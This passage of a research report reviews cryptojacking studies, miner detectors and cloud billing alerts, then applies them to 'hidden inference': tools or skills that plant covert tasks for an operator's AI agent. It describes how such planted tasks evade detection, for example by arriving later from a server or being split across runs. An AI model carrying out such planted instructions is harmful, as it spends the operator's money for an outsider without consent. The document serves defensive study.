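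To mine a cryptocurrency, a computer makes a huge number of guesses at a puzzle, and a correct guess earns new coins. Bitcoin mining needs special hardware, but Monero, another cryptocurrency, uses puzzles that suit ordinary processors. A web page can therefore make its visitors' computers mine Monero while the page is open. In September 2017 a company called Coinhive began offering website owners a short script for this. It kept 30% of the earnings and paid the rest to the account named in the script, even if a hacker had put the script there. Konoth, Vineti and colleagues note in *MineSweeper* that Coinhive reportedly kept all the earnings of accounts it had closed for abuse, so it had little reason to stop infected pages from mining.

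Coinhive also offered AuthedMine, a version that mined only after the visitor agreed, but few sites used it. *Inadvertently Making Cyber Criminals Rich* (Bijmans, Booij and Doerr, 2019) reports a crawl of about 1.8 million sites in the winter of 2018–19, which found AuthedMine on 227 sites and mining without asking on 10,100.

### The 2018 counts

In *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018), Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues first compared the text of landing pages on 138 million domains with NoCoin, a public block list of mining scripts. They then opened some of the pages in Chrome and checked whether the browser loaded a known mining program. Konoth and colleagues searched each site's code for mining keywords and its traffic for messages to mining pools, the servers that give miners puzzles to solve.

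The other two teams examined processor activity. Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues, in *Thieves in the Browser*, looked for a single function that kept the processor busy throughout a 30-second visit. Hong, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *How You Get Shot in the Back*, flagged pages that spent more than 10% of their running time on hashing, the main calculation in mining. They also flagged pages on which a background thread repeated the same sequence of calls for more than 30% of its time.

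| Study | Population | Date | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rüth and colleagues, block list | Landing pages of 138 million domains | 2018 | Text match with NoCoin | Under 0.08% |
| Rüth and colleagues, browser | Landing pages of the Alexa top million | Early May 2018 | Known mining programs loaded by Chrome | 737 sites, about 0.08% |
| Konoth and colleagues | 991,513 sites from the Alexa top million, including inner pages | March 12–19, 2018 | Keywords, pool traffic and background threads | 1,735 sites, 0.18% |
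| Musch and colleagues | Front pages of the Alexa top million | About May 2018 | Sustained processor load | 1,939 sites, 0.19%, or about 1 in 500 |
| Hong and colleagues | 853,936 pages on 548,624 domains, reached from the Alexa top 100,000 | Reported in April 2018 | Hashing time and repeated calls | 2,770 domains, 0.50% |

Alexa ranked websites by popularity. The 2,770 in Hong and colleagues' result are domains, so the share of domains is a better figure than the often-quoted 2,770 out of 853,936 pages (0.32%).

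### Reading the code or running it

Rüth and colleagues' two methods gave similar totals for the Alexa list but mostly identified different sites. The NoCoin block list flagged 993 sites and the browser found mining programs on 737, but only 129 sites were in both groups. NoCoin therefore caught 18% of the mining sites the browser found, and the browser found mining programs on only 13% of the sites NoCoin flagged. NoCoin did somewhat better on .org domains, where it caught 33% of mining sites (450 of 1,372).

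Some of the false hits came from an advertising network for games, in which the team could find no mining code. These hits also skewed the block list's results toward gaming, which was the most common category among its hits. Pornography was the most common category among the sites where the browser found a miner.

Musch and colleagues got a much better result from the same block list. It flagged 1,136 sites, of which 1,049 were also on their own list, a precision of 92%. Their list was broader because it included 567 sites with a mining script that wasn't running. But even if the block list flagged all 567, the other 482 matches were active miners, far more than the 129 in the other study. The teams may have used different versions of NoCoin, and they applied it to different data. Rüth and colleagues checked only the first 65 kilobytes of each page's final text, while Musch and colleagues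 checked the data from their whole crawl. A detector's error rate in one study may therefore be a poor guide to its error rate in another, even when the detector's name and the list of websites are the same.

Switching detectors can also make cryptojacking appear to grow. Hong and colleagues compared their 868 mining sites in the Alexa top 100,000 with the 241 that a Chinese security company had reported two months earlier, and concluded that cryptojacking was increasing rapidly. Some of the increase may be real, but their detector found about twice as many miners as the block lists they tested, so the two counts aren't enough to tell how much.

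### How long to stay, and where to look

Rüth and colleagues found 737 miners in the Alexa top million, and Musch and colleagues found 1,939, although both teams opened front pages in Chrome at about the same time. Most of the miners missing from the lower count had apparently not loaded in that crawl, rather than being absent from the catalogue of about 160 programs that Rüth and colleagues used to recognise miners. Only 796 sites in their crawl loaded any WebAssembly, the fast code format that nearly all browser miners used, compared with 2,477 in Musch and colleagues' crawl.

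The most likely reason the counts differed is the length of the visits. Rüth and colleagues stayed on a page for at most five seconds after it loaded. Musch and colleagues waited up to three seconds for further content and then recorded activity for another five. They also gave slow pages 30 seconds to load, compared with 15 for Rüth and colleagues.

Even a long visit to a front page misses miners elsewhere on the site. Konoth and colleagues also opened three random inner pages of each site, and 744 of the 1,735 miners they found (43%) ran only on inner pages. Most of these were on video sites that started mining when the visitor clicked through to watch something. Without the inner pages, the count would have been 991, or 0.10%.

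The count also depends on whether a miner has to be running. Including the 567 sites with inactive scripts would raise Musch and colleagues' figure from 1 in 500 to 1 in 400. When the team examined some of these sites by hand, they found scripts that nobody had switched on, that waited for a click or a delay, that were broken, that got no response from their server, or that appeared only on some visits. Some of these could still mine on a visitor's computer, such as those waiting for a click. Counting only sites with observed mining-pool traffic would lower the figures. Konoth and colleagues observed such traffic, recognisable or disguised, on only 1,182 of their 1,735 sites, or 0.12% of all the sites they visited.

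### What counts as consent

Konoth and colleagues counted mining as abuse unless the visitor had explicitly agreed to it, for example by clicking a button. They mention an early court case that suggested a clear notice might be enough. Accepting such notices would have lowered their count by only 67 sites, or 4%, and 51 of those were copies of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing index. Musch and colleagues also disregarded notices and opt-outs, and counted every miner that started automatically.

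Whether a miner asks for consent makes more difference to the count when a study only searches for code. Besides the 227 sites with AuthedMine, Bijmans and colleagues found 2,477 with JSEcoin, which also asked for consent before mining. They excluded both groups because none of these sites had started mining. Including them would have raised the total of 10,100 by up to 27%.

### Popular sites are not the whole web

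Bijmans and colleagues also crawled a random sample of 48.9 million domains, about a fifth of the web, and found 5,190 mining sites, or 0.011%. The rate in the Alexa top million had been 0.065% a few weeks earlier, about six times as high. A site with more visitors earns more from mining, so popular sites are more attractive targets. The two rates aren't perfectly comparable, because the random crawl ran from January 11 to April 3, 2019, and some sites visited after Coinhive stopped working on March 8 may have been mining until then.

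Popularity made less difference within the Alexa list. In *Web-based Cryptojacking in the Wild*, an earlier version of their study, Musch, Wressnegger and colleagues (2018) found that miners were only slightly more common on higher-ranked sites. That makes it hard to attribute Hong and colleagues' rate of 0.87% in the top 100,000 to popularity alone. Hong and colleagues also followed links to inner pages and subdomains, and their detector didn't need to recognise a particular miner.

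The rate varied by country too. Miners were about six times as common on Russian domains as on .com domains, while the crawl found only two among 472,323 .us domains.

These rates don't measure how much computing the miners took. Coinhive was on more sites than any other miner, but in one network operator's traffic records for December 2018, the servers of a rival, CoinImp, handled more than twice as much traffic. Rüth and colleagues estimated Coinhive's total output directly from Monero's public ledger, a kind of record that hidden inference doesn't leave. The ledger lists every block of transactions that miners complete, and the team found a way to identify Coinhive's. Those blocks made up 1.18% of the total in mid-2018 and were worth about $150,000 a month. At typical browser speeds, mining that many blocks would take between 58,000 and 292,000 computers running around the clock.

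### What ended the wave

Coinhive announced its closure on February 26, 2019, and stopped mining on March 8. About eight months later, Varlioglu, Ozer and colleagues ran Hong and colleagues' detector on the 2,770 sites it had originally identified and found that only 24 were still mining (*Is Cryptojacking Dead after Coinhive Shutdown?*, 2020).

Most of the sites had stopped mining before the closure, so it can explain the loss of at most a few hundred. Bijmans and colleagues checked the same list on February 12, two weeks before the announcement, and found that only 340 of the 2,435 sites they could reach were still mining.

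A list of old sites also shrinks when mining moves to new sites that aren't on the list. Hong and colleagues followed 1,000 of their mining pages, and a third had disappeared within 15 days. The Alexa counts are better evidence of a real decline. The share of sites found mining fell from 0.18% in March 2018 to 0.065% the following winter. Bijmans and colleagues made the later count with an extended version of Konoth and colleagues' crawler, but this version opened one inner page per site instead of three, which may account for part of the drop. Traffic to the mining services also fell after the summer of 2018.

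Mining had become less profitable. Monero fell from a peak of $400 in early 2018 to about $120 later that year. Musch and colleagues estimated that even in May 2018, when the price was $225, the average site earned only $5.80 a day. Bijmans and colleagues cite an estimate that advertisements paid more than five times as much as mining, unless visitors stayed longer than 5.3 minutes. The average visit to the mining sites in Musch and colleagues' study lasted about three minutes. Coinhive said in its closing message that the service "isn't economically viable anymore". In *Robbery on DevOps*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) also point to updates to the main currencies, which demanded more computing than browsers could supply.

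Some browser mining continued. Varlioglu and colleagues searched a database of web pages for the eight scripts still running on the 24 sites and found them on 632 sites. The same database listed more than 7,000 sites that still contained Coinhive's script in September 2019, so a keyword search would have counted them all as miners even though the script had stopped working six months earlier.

### Build servers and cloud accounts

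Some miners moved to continuous integration services, which automatically build and test a developer's code after each change. Many offer free computing, and they have to run whatever code their users submit. Heavy processor use is normal there, so mining stands out less than in a browser.

Li and colleagues found 1,974 cases of mining on these services between 2014 and 2021, with revenue of more than $20,000 a month. One job had run for 33 months. They found the cases by searching public code and log files for wallet addresses and the names of mining pools. This method finds miners who left such traces, but there is no known total to divide by, so the 1,974 cases can't be turned into a rate.

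Rising cryptocurrency prices made free accounts more attractive to miners. LayerCI's *Crypto miners are killing free CI* says that the total value of cryptocurrencies rose from $190 billion in January 2020 to $2 trillion in April 2021, making it profitable to attack free services full-time. The Record's *Crypto mining gangs are running amok on free cloud computing platforms* lists ten services that miners had abused, including GitHub, GitLab and Microsoft Azure. The miners opened another account when a free trial ran out.

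*The discovery of a massive cryptomining operation leveraging GitHub Actions* (Morin, 2022) describes an operation called PurpleUrchin that automated this process. According to TechTarget's *Cryptomining campaign abused free GitHub account trials*, PurpleUrchin used more than 2,000 accounts on the hosting service Heroku, 900 on the build service Buddy and 30 on GitHub. The provider bears the cost of this kind of mining, and no customer receives a bill that could reveal it.

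Other miners break into paid cloud accounts, where the customer does get a bill. In *The Real Cost of Cryptomining*, Lang (2022) attributes $8,100 of mined currency to a group called TeamTNT and estimates that mining it cost the victims more than $430,000, or $53 for every dollar gained. In *Anatomy of an abusive cryptominer campaign* (December 2024), the web-hosting company Netlify described a campaign that had earned about $6,500 in total, and estimated that it may have used $20,000 to $30,000 of cloud computing in each month it was active. These estimates are for individual campaigns, so they don't show how many cloud accounts mining affects.

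Hidden inference could benefit the outsider much more than cryptojacking. Someone who needs text from a model would otherwise pay about the same price as the operator, so each dollar added to the operator's bill can save the outsider nearly a dollar. A fall in the price of a cryptocurrency would not reduce that saving.

### How to count hidden work in agent tools

Researchers studying agent tools would have to settle the same questions before they started, beginning with which tools to count. A marketplace sample counts unused tools as much as popular ones, so they should also report a rate weighted by use. The two rates could easily differ as much as they did for websites. Tools also change, so the researchers should save a copy of each one and test them all within a short period.

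They would also have to run the tools. If they only read the code, they would count hidden tasks that no longer work, like the leftover Coinhive scripts, and miss tasks that a server sends later.

The runs should resemble real work. A test that installs a tool and calls it once could miss covert use, just as a crawl that visits only landing pages could miss miners elsewhere on a site. Researchers would have to call each of the tool's functions, give the agent tasks of different lengths, and run it long enough to reach a covert task that appears only late in a run.

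The study also needs a rule for what counts as consent. It could report three groups separately: tools that ask before using the operator's model for someone else's benefit, tools that mention this use only in their description, and tools that don't disclose it. Readers who disagree about whether a description is enough could then calculate their own total.

Finally, the researchers should measure the detector's errors. Musch and colleagues built 24 test pages with miners running at different speeds, and their detector found them all. Researchers could do the same with agents by planting hidden tasks in copies of ordinary tools, and could estimate false alarms from tools that they have checked by hand. They could then correct the raw count:

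true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate).

If the detector flags 0.4% of tools, catches half of the planted tasks and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent tools, the estimated share of tools with hidden tasks is (0.4% − 0.1%) / (50% − 0.1%), or about 0.6%. If the false-positive rate were 0.4% instead, the same 0.4% flagged would be consistent with no hidden tasks.

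## Which ways of detecting hidden mining worked, and which carry over to agents?

Detectors of hidden mining worked best when they looked for something miners could change only by giving up most of their income, such as the mining calculation. Addresses and processor load were much easier to change. A hidden task for a language model involves no fixed calculation, so only some of these methods carry over to agents.

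### Addresses and processor load

A block list stops a browser from loading known mining scripts or contacting known mining servers. It works before mining starts, but only against addresses that someone has already reported.

Konoth and colleagues tested this method on May 9, 2018, by revisiting the 1,735 mining sites from their March crawl. Dr. Mine, a tool based on a public block list, found 272 sites still mining. MineSweeper, the team's own detector, found 785, including all 272. The list therefore caught at most 35% of the active miners, even though the team had just updated it. NoCoin had missed even more in one of the 2018 counts. Miners can escape a block list by changing their addresses or disguising their scripts, and 23 of the 28 mining services in the study did so on at least one site.

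An alarm for high processor load needs no list, but miners can avoid it by running more slowly. An alarm set at 50% load would have missed at least 197 of the 1,735 sites, or 11%. Only 12 sites stayed below 25%, although Konoth and colleagues cite another study in which many miners capped their load at about that level. Both counts are minimums because other programs on the crawler's computers raised the measured load.

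The settings in the mining scripts suggest that slow mining was more common. For *SoK*, a review of cryptojacking research, Tekiner, Acar and colleagues (2021) searched the code of 6,269 sites with mining scripts. On 1,384 of them (22%), the script's settings left the processor idle 90% of the time.

Load alarms also flag pages that aren't mining, because games and video can keep a processor just as busy. Raising the threshold reduces these false alarms but lets more slow miners through. One detector in the review measured only processor and memory use, and it caught 81% of miners in its own test.

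### MineSweeper's check of the code

MineSweeper looks for the mining calculation itself. Every browser miner in the study used CryptoNight or a close variant of it. For each guess at the puzzle, CryptoNight fills about 2 MB of memory, then reads, scrambles and rewrites parts of it 524,288 times. A miner also needs all five of CryptoNight's standard cryptographic functions (Keccak, AES, BLAKE, Groestl and Skein) to get correct answers.

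The first part of MineSweeper examines a page's WebAssembly code without running it, so it can raise an alarm before mining starts. It splits the code into functions and counts the instructions typical of cryptography, such as XOR (a bit-by-bit comparison of two numbers) and shifts (which move a number's bits left or right). It focuses on instructions inside loops, because cryptographic code runs mostly in loops. It then compares the counts with fingerprints of the five cryptographic functions.

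In one example, the fingerprint of BLAKE has 80 XORs, 85 left shifts and 32 right shifts. A function with 86, 85 and 33 would be a good match. The only disguise the team saw on the calculation itself was changing the names in the code, which doesn't affect these counts.

Konoth and colleagues tested the check on WebAssembly code collected from the Alexa top million websites in April 2018. Only 40 of the 748 modules they captured were distinct. Of these, 36 were miners and four were harmless: a magazine reader, a video player, a hyphenation library and a library for large numbers.

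| Cryptographic functions found | Miners | Harmless modules |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 30 | 0 |
| Four | 3 | 0 |
| Two | 3 | 0 |
| None | 0 | 4 |

The check made no errors on this set. It caught all 36 miners, so its true-positive rate is above 92% with 95% confidence. But four harmless modules are far too few to estimate the false-positive rate. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all harmless modules would still clear all four about 6% of the time. The harmless modules also did not need cryptography, whereas a password manager or an encrypted chat program would. Konoth and colleagues acknowledge they could not test many such programs, because few websites used WebAssembly for anything except mining.

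The three miners with only two matches came from services whose code the team had not used to make the fingerprints. The check therefore worked less well on unfamiliar miners, and a rule requiring three matches would have missed all three.

### MineSweeper's check of memory use

A miner could disguise its code so heavily that the counts no longer match. MineSweeper's second part therefore observes the program as it runs, using hardware performance counters, which are registers in the processor that count events such as reads from the cache, the fast memory built into the chip. CryptoNight has to use its 2 MB working area constantly, however heavily the code is disguised, and this produces a huge number of cache reads.

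The team recorded these events for ten seconds on each of 28 sites, seven each with miners, video players, WebAssembly games and JavaScript games. On average, the miners read from the first level of cache 15 times as often as the WebAssembly games, the next busiest group, and from the larger third level 5.5 times as often.

Slowing the miner down did not hide it. On a second computer, a Coinhive miner limited to 20% of the processor still read from the first-level cache about 14 times as often as a game. Writes to the third-level cache had separated miners from games on the first computer, but this signal failed on the second, where the game made more of them than the miner.

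Konoth and colleagues compared averages for this part and did not report true-positive or false-positive rates. Reading the counters also requires administrator rights, so a browser can't do it alone and the operating system would have to provide the check.

The strongest argument for MineSweeper is that evading it would cut deeply into a miner's income. A miner could switch to an older code format that the first check doesn't read, and also run at 25% load. The team estimated that doing both would cut its income by about 85%. The most profitable group of sites in the study would have earned about $4,400 a month instead of $31,000, and the counters might still have detected the mining.

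### How well laboratory results hold up

Tekiner and colleagues found that nearly all published detection studies reported near-perfect results. One detector based on hardware counters reportedly reached 99.35% accuracy on 100 mining websites and 320 others, all of which its developers had built. Most studies did not report when their data was collected, although mining sites change quickly. Most also did not report whether the detector worked in real time, and only two measured how much it slowed the user's computer.

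Accuracy can fall when a detector moves to another device. The review reports that CapJack, which uses processor, memory, disk and network activity, was 97% accurate on a single type of Amazon cloud machine and 89% accurate across types. On phones, its accuracy fell from 98% to 86%. CapJack's accuracy also rose with time, from 87% immediately to 99% after 11 seconds.

Outguard, which observes how a page's scripts run, had a true-positive rate of 97.9% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%. If 0.18% of sites mine, as in the March 2018 crawl, only about 14% of the sites it flagged would be mining.

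The most careful test of hardware counters covered malware in general. In *A Cautionary Tale about Detecting Malware Using Hardware Performance Counters*, Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2021) ran 962 malicious and 962 harmless programs 32 times each. They then trained six kinds of classifier in two ways. In the first, recordings of the same program could appear in both the training and test data. In the second, every test program was new to the classifier, as new malware would be.

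The best classifier had an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate) of 84.8% in the first test and 81.3% in the second. The neural network did much worse on new programs, where its true-positive rate fell from 75% to 22%. The best classifier's results still imply a false-positive rate of about 15%. At that rate, it would flag about 190 of the 1,323 programs in a standard Windows 7 installation.

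The team also added ransomware to the text editor Notepad++. The modified editor encrypted a file every five seconds, and five of the six classifiers failed to flag it. The editor's normal activity masked the small amount of extra work.

Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues got much better results in *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (2026, first presented at a conference in 2024), reaching 98.33% accuracy with 16 counters. But a processor can usually read only two to eight counters at once, so a detector that needs 16 has to run the program several times. The best accuracy was about 96% with four counters and 89% with two.

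These results don't refute the earlier study. Zeraatkar and colleagues used 70% of their recordings for training and 30% for testing, but don't say whether they kept all of a program's recordings in the same set. If they didn't, some of the accuracy could come from the classifier recognising programs it had seen in training.

Miners should be easier to detect than malware in general, because they repeat one unusual calculation for as long as they run. But Zhou and colleagues make a broader objection that also applies to agents. Hardware counters record the work a processor does, not whose purpose it serves. For example, ransomware and an honest backup program can both encrypt files, and no hardware counter can show who owns the key.

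### Messages to the mining pool

A miner earns nothing unless it fetches puzzles from a pool and sends back its answers. Most pools use a protocol called Stratum, in which the miner logs in, receives a job and submits a result in plain text. A detector can search network traffic for these messages.

In the March 2018 crawl, this would have caught 1,008 of the 1,735 mining sites, or 58%. Another 174 encoded their messages. Konoth and colleagues saw no recognisable pool traffic from the remaining 553, some of which may have connected only after the crawler left.

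Flagging all encoded traffic would not solve the problem, because most of the flagged sites would have no other evidence of mining. The crawl found 2,377 sites that encoded messages of this type. The team linked only 174 of them (7%) to mining, because those sites also ran more than two background threads, which few ordinary sites do.

A detector that can't read a miner's messages can still identify the miner from their size and timing. Crypto-Aegis, which uses only these two features, has a true-positive rate of 80% to 84% and a false-positive rate of about 1%, according to Tekiner and colleagues. Its data came from three mining programs and three everyday applications, so the false-positive rate is weak evidence of how often it would raise false alarms on a busy office network.

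Miners on servers have adapted too. *CryptoGuard* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern miners use private pools, unusual network ports and encryption, and that fixed rules often fail against them.

### Miners on cloud machines

A cloud customer usually rents a virtual machine that shares a physical computer with others. The hypervisor, the software that runs these virtual machines, can observe each one from outside, so a miner inside has little chance of switching off a detector placed there. MineGuard, which Konoth and colleagues describe as the work most similar to their cache check, reads hardware counters from the hypervisor to detect mining on CPUs and GPUs.

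A customer may not have such a detector. Virtual machines can have their own counters, but these are usually off by default and the cloud provider has to enable them (Foreman, 2018, *A Survey of Cyber Security Countermeasures Using Hardware Performance Counters*). Zhou and colleagues add that counters give different values in virtual machines than on physical ones, so a detector trained on one may do worse on the other.

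CryptoGuard runs inside the machine and doesn't use hardware counters. Park and colleagues began by showing why an alarm for high processor use would fail there. They limited the miners' processor use and ran them alongside ordinary server software, such as a web server and a database. Some miners used about as much of the processor as the server software, and some used less. One changed its process number every few seconds, which makes it hard for an administrator to find and stop.

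CryptoGuard instead monitors system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. It first estimates how often each type of call occurs across the whole machine, which takes little memory, and a neural network classifies the pattern as suspicious or not. If it is suspicious, CryptoGuard examines each process's recent calls to find the miner.

Part of the signal comes from a method used to hide mining. Several miners frequently make a call that lets other programs use the processor first, which keeps their load low but makes the call conspicuous.

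Park and colleagues tested CryptoGuard with 123 real samples of mining malware. It had an F1 score of 96.12% at finding infected machines and 92.26% at identifying the miner, and used an average of 0.06% of each machine's processor time. A score of 92.26% would be risky for a program that kills processes automatically, so CryptoGuard first looks for further evidence, such as an entry in the machine's task scheduler that restarts the miner. Of the 123 samples, 40 had made such an entry. CryptoGuard might not kill a miner that leaves no evidence of this kind.

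The second step also sorts miners into known families, so a new family could be harder to identify. A detector like this could still find miners much sooner. Park and colleagues mention one miner, WatchDog, that had operated for two years before anyone noticed it.

### Cijitter removes the profit

Li and colleagues thought mining was too hard to detect reliably on build services, where high load is normal, so they built Cijitter, which makes mining unprofitable instead.

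Cijitter looks for programs that access memory steadily and very often, as miners do, and inserts delays into them. A miner has to complete a series of puzzles under time limits, so the delays hurt it far more than they hurt an ordinary build. In tests, Cijitter slowed mining jobs by an average of 95.3% (range 93.1% to 97.3%), while 94.3% of ordinary jobs lost less than 10% of their speed.

The service doesn't have to decide whether any particular job is mining, so a mistake only makes a developer wait a little longer. If it did have to decide, a mistake could cancel the job or close the account. About one ordinary job in 18 slowed down by 10% or more, which might matter to a team that runs hundreds of builds a day.

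A 95.3% loss of speed would cut the $20,000 a month that miners earned on these services to about $940. The miners weren't paying for the computers, so they would still make money, but they would have to open new accounts whenever a service closed the old ones.

### What an operator of agents can use

If an outsider makes an agent start a miner on the operator's own machine, all of these detectors still apply. Alibaba's firewall detected its model's mining from the network traffic. Hidden inference is harder to detect, because the model does ordinary language work, usually on a provider's hardware.

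| Signal or defence against mining | Nearest equivalent for agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Address on a block list | List of malicious tools, publishers and servers | Yes, but only for known ones |
| Processor load | Tokens, model calls and length of the run | Partly, because honest runs also vary |
| Mining code | Text in a skill or tool result that asks for unrelated work | Partly, because the request has no fixed form |
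| Cache events | None | No |
| Messages to a pool | Text that the agent sends to the tool or another outside address | Partly, because the tool also needs honest input |
| System calls on a cloud machine | System calls by a tool on the operator's machine | Only for what the tool does there |
| Delays that remove the profit | Limits on what the tool gets back | Possibly, but it needs testing |

Cache events have no useful equivalent for agents, even when the operator runs the model on its own hardware. The same model performs both the user's task and the hidden one, using the same kinds of calculation. A counter could show that the model ran for longer, but a token count shows that too. The objection about the encryption key is stronger here because the two tasks may differ only in who wanted the answer.

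Reading a tool's code or instructions is more promising, but a hidden task can take any form that the model understands. It could be a translation, a review or a piece of code, any of which could also be a normal part of a user's work. MineSweeper relied on five functions that every CryptoNight miner needed, but hidden tasks have no such common part. The tool's server can also send the task later, when nobody is checking. Similarly, 139 of the mining sites in the March 2018 crawl stopped running their code when a visitor opened the browser's developer tools.

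Agent operators have one advantage over the people who searched for miners. The model has to read the hidden task, so the task appears in its input and a complete trace will contain it. A person or another model can then compare the task with what the user asked for.

The closest equivalent to pool traffic is the text an agent sends out, including sampling replies and later calls to the same tool. The operator's software handles this text before it leaves, so it can keep a copy even if the connection is encrypted. A 1,000-word story sent to a code summariser would be easy to spot, but a hidden 30-word answer could look like part of the summary. Steering may leave no trace in this text, because the outsider may not need a reply.

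Hiding is also much cheaper for someone misusing an agent than it was for miners. Suppose the author of the code summariser wants the same 1,000-word story, which costs the operator 2.7 cents, but spreads it over ten runs to keep each one inconspicuous. If the hidden instruction takes 100 tokens, repeating it nine more times adds about 0.4 cents at the Opus 5.5 price. The operator pays this increase of about 13%, whereas the miner that evaded MineSweeper's code check lost 85% of its income.

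Cijitter's delays would do little against hidden inference, because a finished text is usually worth as much an hour later. Limiting what the tool receives could reduce the gain from hidden inference, as the delays do for mining. If an honest summary takes 400 tokens and the agent software cuts off every sampling reply at 500, the tool's author can get at most 100 extra tokens per run, worth 0.2 cents, instead of a story worth 2.7 cents. This removes more than 90% of the gain, and the software doesn't have to judge which replies contain hidden work.

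The author could evade the limit by making the model write a shorter summary, but users might notice. The limit would also cut off honest summaries that need more than 500 tokens. Deciding whether it is worth using would require measuring how many ordinary runs it damages, as Li and colleagues did for ordinary builds.

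## Can a cloud bill reveal it, and how soon?

A cloud bill can reveal covert use that is large compared with the operator's usual spending. The delay ranges from under an hour to about two and a half days, depending on the provider. Small, steady use can go unnoticed for years. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer software that checks bills for unusual changes, so operators who use their clouds don't have to build their own.

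### From a model call to an alert

After each model call, the provider counts and prices the tokens and adds the charge to the customer's total for that service.

The totals then go into the provider's cost reports, which is usually the slowest step. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says the data its detector uses can be up to 24 hours old. Harness, which sells cost-management software, says cloud providers also often revise their billing data days or even weeks later.

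Next, a model forecasts the customer's normal spending. A simple model averages recent days, while AWS's also accounts for weekly and monthly patterns and natural growth. Since November 2025, AWS's detector has compared the latest 24 hours with the same hours on previous days (AWS, 2025). The old version compared an unfinished day with complete ones, which delayed alerts.

If spending exceeds the forecast by more than a set threshold, the software sends an alert. According to AWS, new customers by default get an alert only if the excess is above both $100 and 40% of expected spending. Smaller anomalies appear only in the billing console. In the earlier $400-a-month example, these defaults would normally miss both the hidden task, which raised the bill by 3%, and the wasteful tool, which raised it by 30%.

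### Amazon, Microsoft and Google compared

| | Amazon | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | At least 10 days | Forecast uses the last 60 days | No minimum given |
| How often it runs | About three times a day | Daily | Near real-time estimates for AI services; not stated for other alerts |
| Delay after use | Up to 24 hours | 36 to 60 hours | 20 to 40 minutes for AI services, otherwise the next day |
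| Level | Service, account, tag or cost category | Subscription | Project, or one AI service within a project |
| AI model services | Yes, including other companies' models on Bedrock | Presumably, within the subscription's total | Yes |
| Marketplace purchases | No, except models on Bedrock | Unclear | Not mentioned |

Microsoft's detector runs 36 hours after each day ends, so it would not check a model call made just after midnight until 60 hours later. The 36-hour figure comes from a vendor's blog post, Lucidity's *Azure Cost Anomaly Detection in Near Real Time*, which cites Microsoft's documentation. The 60-day forecast comes from Microsoft (2022), so the method may have changed since.

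Nambi (2026) announced Google's fast alerts as a preview feature in July, in *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls*. These alerts use estimated costs instead of waiting for the final ones. According to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*, customers can't change the thresholds for these alerts, but they can for the slower ones.

Until recently, Amazon's detector ignored marketplace purchases, including Claude, which Anthropic sells this way on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. The Register's *Bedrock and a hard place* describes a customer whose first warning was a $30,000 invoice for using Claude on Bedrock. The customer had been paying with credits and got no notice when they ran out. AWS extended the detector to other companies' models on Bedrock on August 19, 2026 (AWS, 2026).

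Other marketplace purchases still need a separate budget, according to Barking Iguana, a software developer's blog. If an embedded tool charges per call through the marketplace, its author could profit from unnecessary calls without triggering an anomaly alert. A cloud provider's detector also misses inference bought directly from a model company, since those charges don't appear on the cloud bill.

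A detector can miss an increase in spending if a decrease offsets it within the total being monitored. AWS gives the example of a customer whose storage costs rise while computing costs fall by the same amount. A monitor on the account's total would detect nothing, but a monitor on each service would catch the rise in storage. Microsoft's detector compares only a subscription's total, so it could miss covert use in a week when legitimate use falls.

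### How often the detectors are wrong

Amazon's and Google's documentation gives no true-positive or false-positive rates for their detectors. AWS says its 2025 algorithm reduces false positives. In Classmethod's *I tried testing the improvement of AWS Cost Anomaly Detection's "faster detection"*, a practitioner examined logs from three accounts after the change, too few to estimate an error rate.

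If daily spending follows a normal distribution, an alert set at three standard deviations above the average will go off by chance on about one day in 740. AWS allows up to 501 monitors, which together would produce about two false alarms every three days. The actual rate is probably higher, because real spending also jumps occasionally due to events such as product launches and month-end jobs.

The billing data can be wrong too. In *AWS's own alarms saw the problem coming, and still didn't stop it*, Heaton (2026) recounts how a faulty configuration change on July 16, 2026, made AWS show some customers estimated charges in the quadrillions of dollars. The error affected estimates and anomaly alerts but not actual charges. AWS's internal alarms detected it within eight minutes but didn't stop the process or notify the engineers. The company started investigating about four and a half hours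 later, after customers complained.

### Runaway AI bills

Several of the largest surprise bills of 2026 involved Google API keys that were visible on public web pages. These keys originally only identified a project for billing, so developers had little reason to hide them. But when someone enabled the Gemini API in a project, the project's existing keys gained access to Gemini without explicit warning, according to ThaiCERT's *Thousands of Publicly Exposed Google Cloud API Keys Risk Unauthorized Access*.

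These cases involved misused keys rather than embedded tools, but they show how much an operator can lose before receiving any billing warning. TechRadar reports that one developer revoked a key within minutes of receiving a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400 because of the reporting delay.

| Case | Cost | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Startup in Mexico, misused Google key | $82,314 | Two days |
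| Firebase user, exposed Google key | €54,000 | 13 hours |
| Three-person agency, stolen AWS keys | $14,000 | One day |
| Amazon, its own Claude project | $1.8 million | Five months before anyone noticed |

The startup's three developers normally spent about $180 a month on Google services, according to Techzine. The Firebase user described the second case in a post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*. The agency's case comes from Wiggers's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails*, which also mentions an agent that set up $6,531 worth of oversized cloud machines in 24 hours, though no theft was involved.

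Amazon used Claude to match author records with products in its store. The Next Web's *Amazon spent $1.8m on a Claude job that failed* says the project went 860% over budget, which implies a budget of about $190,000. Over five months, $1.8 million is roughly $12,000 a day, slightly less than the agency lost in one day. That loss was a crisis for the agency, but Amazon took months to notice its overspending, likely in part because $12,000 a day is a tiny part of its spending and because it had approved the project, so people expected it to cost something.

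Operators can get an earlier warning if they monitor model calls as well as costs. AWS's activity log records a model call within minutes, but the cost appears about a day later (InfoQ, 2026). An alarm on the number of calls or tokens could have alerted the agency on the same day.

### A $40,000 day and a $50-a-day leak

Suppose an operator spends an average of $1,000 a day, with a standard deviation of $100. The detector sends an alert when a day's spending exceeds $1,300, which is three standard deviations above the average.

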